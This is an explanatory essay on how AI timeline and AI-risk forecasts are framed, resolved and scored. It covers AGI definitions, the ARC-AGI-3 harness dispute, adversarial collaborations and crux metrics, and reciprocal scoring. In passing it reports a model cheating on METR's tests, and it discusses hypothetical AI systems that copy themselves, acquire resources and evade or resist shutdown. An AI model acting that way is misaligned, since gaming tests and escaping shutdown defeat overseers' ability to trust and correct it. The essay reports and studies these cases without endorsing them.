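A definition can be too strict and too loose at once. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, criticizes the "general AI" question on both counts. The question requires skill at robotics, which an AI doesn't need for most office jobs. But it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most of those jobs. A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies the question AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the question was too weak, though they had staked very little on it.

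#### Letting a panel decide

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a different approach, in which the institute asked its panel when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system can't cost more than five times as much as the human labour.

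This avoids depending on one old video game. But nobody will test a system in every occupation, so panellists will have to judge from partial evidence, and they may disagree. A footnote on the same page gives a different definition, which requires AGI to outperform the top humans rather than the 90th percentile. A system that was better than nine lawyers in ten but worse than the best lawyer could meet the first definition but not the footnote's.

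Forecasts of what a panel will choose are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, but it described the answers as the chances of those scenarios. The two differ, because someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" is also certain that most of the panel won't. The institute changed its wording after readers explained the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

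#### Why the dates differ

| Question | Median forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 |
| Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | The institute's panel, April and May 2026 |

The panel gave its dates on the assumption that a majority will agree before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% in the year by which experts gave 62.5% on that assumption, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. They gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that year is around 2057. The gap between the panel and Metaculus is therefore wider than it looks in the table.

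The two Metaculus medians are about four years apart. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so most of the difference likely comes from the definitions. But forecasts can also differ under the same definition. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters used the same definition as Metaculus in 2022 and gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, while an undated snapshot of Metaculus shows a 75% chance by October 2036. This difference could be because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, or because Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours thinks it does.

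The gap of 18 years or more between the panel and the "general AI" question reflects differences in both the questions and the forecasters. The panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation and sets a limit on price, and the panel might take years to agree even after a system qualified. The forecasters are also different people. Somebody would have to ask the same people both questions to separate the two causes.

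Median forecasts also change over time. When someone created the Manifold market on weak AGI, the Metaculus median for it was 18 October 2025. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had moved to 19 April 2027 by the end of August 2025 and to August 2028 by July 2026, although AI systems improved a great deal over this period. Perhaps forecasters had come to doubt that anyone would run these particular tests. If so, the later dates are little evidence about when AI will be able to pass them.

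### From a slogan to a question

To turn the claim "AI will surpass us by 2030" into a question people can resolve, we have to name a task, a comparison group, a threshold, a source, a date and a judge.

Suppose the person making the claim picks the task of finding breast cancer on screening scans. "Us" could mean ordinary people, who can't read scans at all, or the average radiologist, or the best ones. The choice also matters for AGI. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) compared AI with a top-5% human who can consult experts, a much harder standard than a typical graduate working alone. For the scans, we might choose the 20 radiologists with the best records in a national screening programme.

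"Surpass" needs a threshold. An AI could find more cancers simply by flagging everyone, so we might require it to find at least 5% more cancers than the radiologists with no more false alarms. The source could be a published trial covering at least 100,000 scans, in which doctors follow up the women for two years to see who has cancer. "By 2030" might mean before the year begins or before it ends, so we write 31 December 2030. Finally, we name three people who will decide by majority vote if anyone disputes the result. The question is now:

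"By 31 December 2030, will researchers publish a trial of at least 100,000 breast-screening scans in which an AI working alone outperformed the 20 radiologists with the best records in the same programme? To count, the AI must have found at least 5% more of the cancers confirmed within two years than those radiologists did, with no more false alarms."

Writing the question out reveals a problem with its deadline. The follow-up takes two years, so the scans have to take place by the end of 2028, and a system built in 2029 can't count. If that isn't what the person meant, they can move the deadline or accept a quicker measure of success. The question could also resolve "no" because nobody paid for the trial. The writer could avoid this by making the forecast conditional on someone running the trial.

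The person may well object that they meant more than breast scans. They could write twenty such questions about different kinds of work and say in advance how many would have to come out "yes". Some claims would still be too loose for a formal tournament. *Long list of AI questions* sorted proposed questions into those suitable for a tournament and those nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, but called the boundary "fairly arbitrary". Fewer of the questions would suit Metaculus, which wants rigorous rules, than Manifold, which accepts almost any question.

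### A passed test and a disputed claim

A question can be resolved "yes" while the original claim remains in dispute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation uses the games to look for any remaining gap between AI and that standard.

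ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (the software around a model). In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. The other harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and the best score was 99.9%. The choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned, since Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with reasoning effort set to none.

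If someone had asked in August whether Astra would score at least 90%, the right answer would depend on which harness they meant. Both are defensible, since the standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the other shows what customers could get from Astra by using features that OpenAI offers. The dispute began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was.

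News coverage then mixed the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's reporters had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a large improvement.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. A low score would have shown that Astra couldn't do something people can, but a high score shows only that these games no longer reveal a gap. If both sides gave up the word "AGI", as Chalmers suggests, they could still disagree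 about how well Astra learns skills outside the games, and other tests could help settle that.

The results also don't show that Astra is superhuman at the games. In the second harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median among those who finished each level. Astra might not do as well against the best players.

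### Questions that nobody can resolve

Some forecasting questions are annulled, meaning they are withdrawn without any forecast being declared right or wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) say this happens to about 8% of Metaculus questions. They built a system in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about current affairs, and estimated that only about 4% of these would need annulling. The estimate is based on 100 questions that an expert checked by hand. Three of those needed annulling, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

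In all three cases the data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped officials from collecting one set, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the figures. These questions ran for only a few months. If a question's source has a 2% chance of disappearing each year, the chance that it disappears within 25 years is about 40%. The Loebner contest, which the "weakly general AI" question uses as a standard, has not taken place since 2019. Forecasters can still ask whether a system would have won, but somebody has to judge whether it would have.

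A source can also change its figures. The Next Web reports that OpenAI altered five of the published results for Astra and its rivals after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was listed as 4.2% at first, 2% later that day and then 4.2% again. The answer to a question about whether the rate was below 3% would have depended on when someone checked. Question writers can guard against this by naming a second source and the exact time at which to check the figure.

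Disputes over the judge are harder to prevent. In the early version of its AGI question, Metaculus left contested cases to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing. On the Manifold market about weak AGI, the creator wanted agreement from "industry experts", and a trader refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased. It helps if both sides name the judge before the outcome is known, because then neither can pick someone to get the verdict they want.

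### Bets

People who disagree about AI sometimes bet money on it, which gives them a reason to write careful terms. In 1968 the Scottish chess player David Levy bet the computer scientist John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the strongest program of the time, but in 1989 he lost to Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue. The bet settled whether a program could beat Levy by 1978, but not whether one eventually would, which McCarthy turned out to be right about.

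The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet in 2002 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The loser pays for a $20,000 donation to charity. Each of three judges must interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. Jones and Bergen's experiments don't count, because their longest conversations lasted 15 minutes.

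Good terms don't always prevent a dispute. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 about programs that draw pictures from descriptions. He would win if, by June 2025, one of them got at least three of five difficult scenes right, with ten tries at each. One scene was a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. After three months Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. But Imagen's operators didn't let it draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the scenes with robots, and readers objected. He accepted that he had spoken too soon. Later programs met the original terms, and he claimed victory again in 2025.

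Someone who bets on human extinction and wins can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Yudkowsky's even-money bet with Caplan is also a loan. He got $100 in 2017 and must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if the world survives, which amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Suppose that, if he had been certain the world would survive, he would have agreed to repay at most $129, or about 2% a year. Then the bet is worth taking only if he thinks the chance of the world ending first is more than about 35%. If he would have repaid up to $189, or about 5% a year, a chance of 6% would be enough. We can't work out what he believed from the bet without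 knowing how much he valued having the money early.

The result also won't be much evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. If people are still here in 2030, Caplan gets his $200. But if nobody has built a superintelligence by then, Yudkowsky can still consistently believe that the first one will kill everyone.

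## Finding observations that would change both sides' minds

Yudkowsky and Caplan would learn more from a bet on a crux, which is a question whose answer would change what someone believes about a larger question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

### Eight weeks of argument

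*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes its project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the year before. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, helped choose them.

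The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. They also argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

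The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six cited the public and political reaction to AI that spring as their reason. One of these three made the largest change of all, from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised their forecasts went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly after deciding that an AI with no connection to human beings was more likely than they had thought.

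#### Did they understand each other?

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never taken in the arguments for concern. The organisers therefore gave the sceptics extra reading, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. At the end, both groups listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought AI was improving fast, that nobody knew how to control its goals, and that competition would make companies careless.

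A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed, though, that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that human survival would require many things to go right. Three of the concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, since people can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

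### Grading a crux

A crux is most useful if its answer would change someone's forecast a lot and isn't already obvious to them. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these two requirements in a measure called value of information.

Suppose Dana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that testers will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 30% if they did. She then has to lower it to 5% if they don't, because her two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the one she holds now:

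0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

If she said she would stay at 10% after a "no", her average would be 14%, so her current estimate should already be 14%, not 10%. To save time, the researchers asked participants only what they would believe after a "yes" and used this rule to work out what they would believe after a "no".

Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the crux. Written out, the formula is

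VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

where D measures how far a new forecast p is from an old forecast q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. If a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens, D is the expected improvement in score from switching from q to p when p is right. For Dana, D is 0.067 after a "yes" and 0.0073 after a "no", so the value of information is about 0.019. By the same formula, the value for an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen is 0.141, so her crux is about 14% as informative as the oracle.

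Suppose Sam, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.1%. He gives the same finding a 1% chance and would raise his forecast to 1% if it happened. If testers find nothing, his forecast falls to about 0.09%. Because he thinks the tenfold increase is unlikely, the question is worth only about 2% as much to him as the oracle.

Dana's and Sam's estimates are now 9.9 percentage points apart. If testers find the dangerous abilities, hers rises to 30% and his to 1%. The gap widens to 29 points, even though both are more worried. If testers find nothing, the gap shrinks to 4.9 points.

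To judge what a question would do to a disagreement, the researchers used a second measure, value of discrimination. They took the size of the disagreement now and subtracted its expected size once the answer is known:

VOD = G(now) − P(C) × G(if C) − P(not C) × G(if not C)

The disagreement G between two forecasts a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a). Since two people may also disagree about P(C), the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. Dana's odds on C are 1 to 4 and Sam's are 1 to 99, so the mean is about 1 to 20, or a 4.8% chance. G is 0.20 now, and would be 0.47 after a "yes" and 0.09 after a "no". The expected disagreement once the answer is known is about 0.10, roughly half the current level. The question therefore has a positive value, which makes it a convergent crux. A question with a negative value is called a divergent crux.

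It is less clear who should expect this convergence. By Dana's own estimate, her forecast will stay the same on average. Her forecast would fall to an average of about 6% only if we replaced her 20% chance of a "yes" with the compromise figure of 4.8%. So the measure partly depends on assuming that the more worried person is wrong about what testers will find.

### What 2030 could show

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour on each of four. The table gives each group's median answers to some of these questions. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

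| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
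| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| The American economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

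(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row needn't fit together.)

The question about economic growth was one of six that had no value for the median person in either group. Many participants didn't think 4% growth would be surprising or have much to do with extinction. Another of the six was whether the American government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

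Each group's most informative question was about whether people it trusted would change their minds. The question about safety researchers was worth 2.4% of the oracle to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. The question about superforecasters was worth 1.2% to the sceptics and 0.4% to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people who reason well had changed their minds, convincing evidence must have turned up, rather than simply deferring to them. If so, the questions don't identify what that evidence would be.

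Each person's own best question was worth more, with a median of 5.3% of the oracle's value in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

The question about METR was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake (an alias), a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Using a compromise estimate of a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, the researchers expect the question to remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they describe as about 1.2 percentage points. However, the 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure, and weighting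 the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

By contrast, the pair can expect the question about safety researchers to leave them further apart. Riley, at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move either way. Claire gave the researchers only a 1% chance of changing their minds, so the compromise figure makes a "no" very likely, which would move Riley further from Claire.

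#### How far to trust these answers

People find it hard to predict how their own minds will change. Concerned participants estimated what the risk would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When they spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate was 37%. When they spent an hour, it was 17%, which was below their starting forecast, and individual estimates ranged from 6% to 90%. They also tended to say that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but several then lowered their forecasts because politicians had started to take AI seriously.

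People may also picture different events when they answer the same question. If the question is about a system that "resisted shutdown", someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine it fighting off a government, while a sceptic may imagine a program that only technically met the definition. Their answers could be very different even if they would react the same way to any particular incident. A question writer can reduce this problem by describing the incident in more detail.

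Almost all the questions run until 2030, so a "no" usually can't come before then, though a "yes" could. METR's discovery that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests doesn't resolve the question about METR, because that question requires three specific abilities. A "yes" would favour the concerned group's forecast over the sceptics' by 25 to 1, since the concerned group gave it a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. A "no" would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far a group that was right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

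The sceptics' forecasts also limit how far they can expect any early crux to change their minds. It would be inconsistent for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% to see more than a 10% chance of one day putting it above 1%, so they must consider a large update unlikely.

### Trees of questions

Several surprising answers together might change people's minds more than one would. The adversarial collaboration didn't ask participants what they would believe if two or more cruxes came out "yes", but forecasters can work this out by building a conditional tree. They start with one crux, then ask what they would most want to know next if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no". Each path through the tree ends in a forecast of the larger question.

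We can extend Dana's crux by adding a follow-up question for each test result. If testers find the dangerous abilities, she will want to know whether developers can reliably control such systems by 2040. If testers don't find them, she will want to know whether AI has begun to design its own successors by then.

| By 2030 | By 2040 | Chance of this path | Dana's forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
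| Dangerous abilities found | Developers can control them | 12% | 10% |
| Dangerous abilities found | Developers can't control them | 8% | 60% |
| Not found | AI designs its successors | 20% | 14% |
| Not found | AI doesn't design its successors | 60% | 2% |

The final forecasts, weighted by the chance of each path, still average 10%. But the two questions together are worth about 28% as much as the oracle, twice as much as the first alone. In this tree, discovering dangerous abilities wouldn't necessarily leave Dana more worried than she is today.

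The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach in a 2024 study. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who helped them produce 75 questions bearing on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate each question's value of information. The interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

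This suggests that asking experts what would change their minds is a good way to find questions. But eight forecasters are a small sample. Superforecasters also tend to think extinction is very unlikely, so even questions nine times as informative may not be very informative. The study measured what these forecasters expected to learn, which might differ from what they will learn. Large trees are also hard to complete, because ten yes-or-no questions in a row would give 1,024 paths, and few people have a considered opinion about what they would believe at the end of each one.

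### Agreement over a thousand years

If the two groups mostly agree about the next few years, or can't find anything in that period that would settle the matter, they may disagree about what happens later. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. "Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the population falling by half and average well-being dropping below 4 out of 10.

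| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(These are also separate medians, so they don't add up exactly.)

The totals are surprisingly close, and part of the dispute seems to be about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics thought that even an AI that could do 95% of mental work would leave important tasks to people, and that robots would take much longer to develop. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

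But the groups may disagree about which bad outcomes are likely, even though their totals are similar. The concerned group's median forecast for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse without killing everyone, compared with 2% from the concerned group. The dispute also goes beyond whether a few people would survive. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

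### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also think the groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group pointed out that many large animals died out when humans reached new continents, and thought we should expect something similar if we become the less intelligent species.

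One concerned participant, alias Teshi, noticed that the two groups multiply different probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then about 3%. But if survival requires five things to go right, with the same 50% chance at each step, the risk is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the two groups disagree about which outcome to expect if nothing special happens. Asking each side what its list leaves out would help, because a catastrophe could happen by a route the sceptics haven't listed, and people could survive in a way the concerned group hasn't thought of.

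The sceptics had left this point about survival out of their summary of the other side's view, so it may be the part of the disagreement that eight weeks of discussion clarified least.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal reasoners start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them, then those current probabilities must be equal. Real people aren't ideal reasoners, but the theorem can help explain why they keep disagreeing. They may have started from different probabilities, or they may not trust each other's reasoning. The participants' answers about whose change of mind would matter to them are evidence of a lack of trust.

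#### Long arguments and motives

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about why. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while people who expect things to continue can point to history. The long arguments would then be a result of the concerned group's position rather than a cause of it.

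Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. The reader wrote that if an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. However, those records are mostly for much shorter forecasts, so they don't show who is better at forecasting what AI will do over 77 years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days.

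The same reader raised possible bias. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That is a reason to check the researchers' arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Sceptics can have motives too, such as not wanting to look gullible. We could partly test for bias by seeing whether the same people trust long arguments on subjects where they have nothing at stake. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a study of this kind.

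#### Disagreements that evidence can't prove

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that deep disagreements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are philosophical rather than technical. They ask why "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, disagree with sceptics, and they set aside whether AGI would help or harm us. In their view, both sides depend on answers to three questions that are "not liable to scientific proof": whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

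Nobody can prove an answer to the last question, but observation can still make one answer more likely. Fisher and Severini describe a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks technological progress as a whole is exponential, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks such trends follow S-curves that flatten near a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1% of the ceiling, this rate is 99% of the rate on an exponential curve, so the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart. At half the ceiling, it is only half the exponential rate, and the difference is easy to see in good data.

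People can observe when such forecasts go wrong, as one of Modis's did. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans now use the internet. This is a reason to trust the ceilings he predicts less, though he had called the forecast notional and one bad fit doesn't refute his general view.

Kurzweil's view is harder to test, because he says that each technology will level off and a new one will then take over. A slowdown in computer chips alone wouldn't count against it. Evidence from many fields would be more relevant, and Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Supporters of accelerating progress could reply that AI will reverse this trend, and economists will be able to measure whether it does.

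Participants in the 2023 collaboration estimated the probability of such a transformation, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43%, the sceptics' was 2%, and the concerned group's lowest forecast was above the sceptics' highest. The answer will be known by 2071, but the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make them think an existential catastrophe was more likely, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight said it would make them think a catastrophe was less likely, since people would apparently have learned to control AI, and four said it would make no difference.

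## Scoring and reporting forecasts that cannot be checked

Economists can score the participants' forecasts of such growth in 2071. The forecasts of existential catastrophe before 2100 can't be scored until 2100 unless a catastrophe happens sooner, in which case there may be no survivors to score them.

### Why a score needs an outcome

The usual way to grade a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In its common form it is

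(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. The score she expects is

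q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%.

Some reasonable-looking formulas aren't proper. If we scored her by the plain distance between p and o, she would expect a score of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain of rain, so she would do better to lie.

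The formula requires the outcome, o, so it can't score a forecast whose outcome nobody can observe. Prizes for predicting extinction have the same drawback as bets on it, because the winner can't collect. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* also raises this problem. A forecaster who cared only about winning should give extinction a 0% chance, since she can collect only in futures where 0% was the best answer.

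If people survive until 2100, the outcome will barely separate the forecasters' scores. Someone who gave extinction a 0.1% chance would score 0.000001, and someone who gave it 3% would score 0.0009. On an ordinary question where the event happens, saying 69% instead of 70% worsens a forecaster's score by nearly seven times the gap between those two scores.

### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask both teams the same questions. They pay each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other team's median.

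Suppose Maria gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the other team's median is 14%. Her score is (0.10 − 0.14)², or 0.0016, which the organisers can calculate the same day.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in 1936. Entrants in a newspaper contest win by picking the faces that the other entrants will pick, so they have no reason to pick the faces they find prettiest. Maria could similarly guess what everyone else will say, so it isn't obvious why she would do any research.

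Karger and colleagues give an example of three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all choose the same number, none of them can gain by changing their answer. This is true even if the number is 0, so the prize alone doesn't ensure a careful forecast.

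Suppose Anna always works carefully, and Bob and Charlie know that one of the three does. If they also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they can win only by working carefully too. This is why the organisers choose people with good records. But it is doubtful that careful work leads everyone to the same number on AI. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants spent weeks on the question and ended up with median forecasts more than 100 times apart.

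Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a forecaster's satisfaction is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the true answer and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. The number α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the others. C(e) measures how burdensome her effort, e, is to her. More effort gives her more precise evidence about θ.

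A forecaster does best by reporting a weighted average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of what the others will say. Under the model's assumption that everyone's evidence is independent and centred on the truth, her own evidence is her best guide to both, so she reports what it suggests. A bigger prize gives her more reason to gather better evidence, even though she is never paid for being right.

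#### Ways to cheat

A forecaster who finds an important article in a language few people read might leave it out of her forecast because she expects the other team to miss it. To reduce this risk, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

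A forecaster might also agree on an answer with a friend on the other team. The organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous or using more than two. They can discourage laziness by requiring everyone to contribute to team discussions. A forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic has a reason to move her answer towards theirs. Karger and colleagues rely on the quality of the forecasters to prevent this, though their records are mostly on short-run questions.

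### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested whether people forecast well under this method by using questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100, and a second group that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they drew the winners at random.

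They measured accuracy by the squared distance between each person's middle estimate and the true value, and put all ten questions on a common scale where lower scores are better.

| Group | People | Median error, middle estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
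| Paid for closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two paid groups did about equally well on the main measure, and both beat the control group. The group paid for closeness to the outcome did slightly better on the second measure, which also used people's estimates of how high or low each quantity might be.

This is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match the facts. The two paid groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey. But the method worked partly because the superforecasters on the panel were the most accurate group on questions about the next few weeks, and nobody knows whether they would also be the most accurate on questions about 2100.

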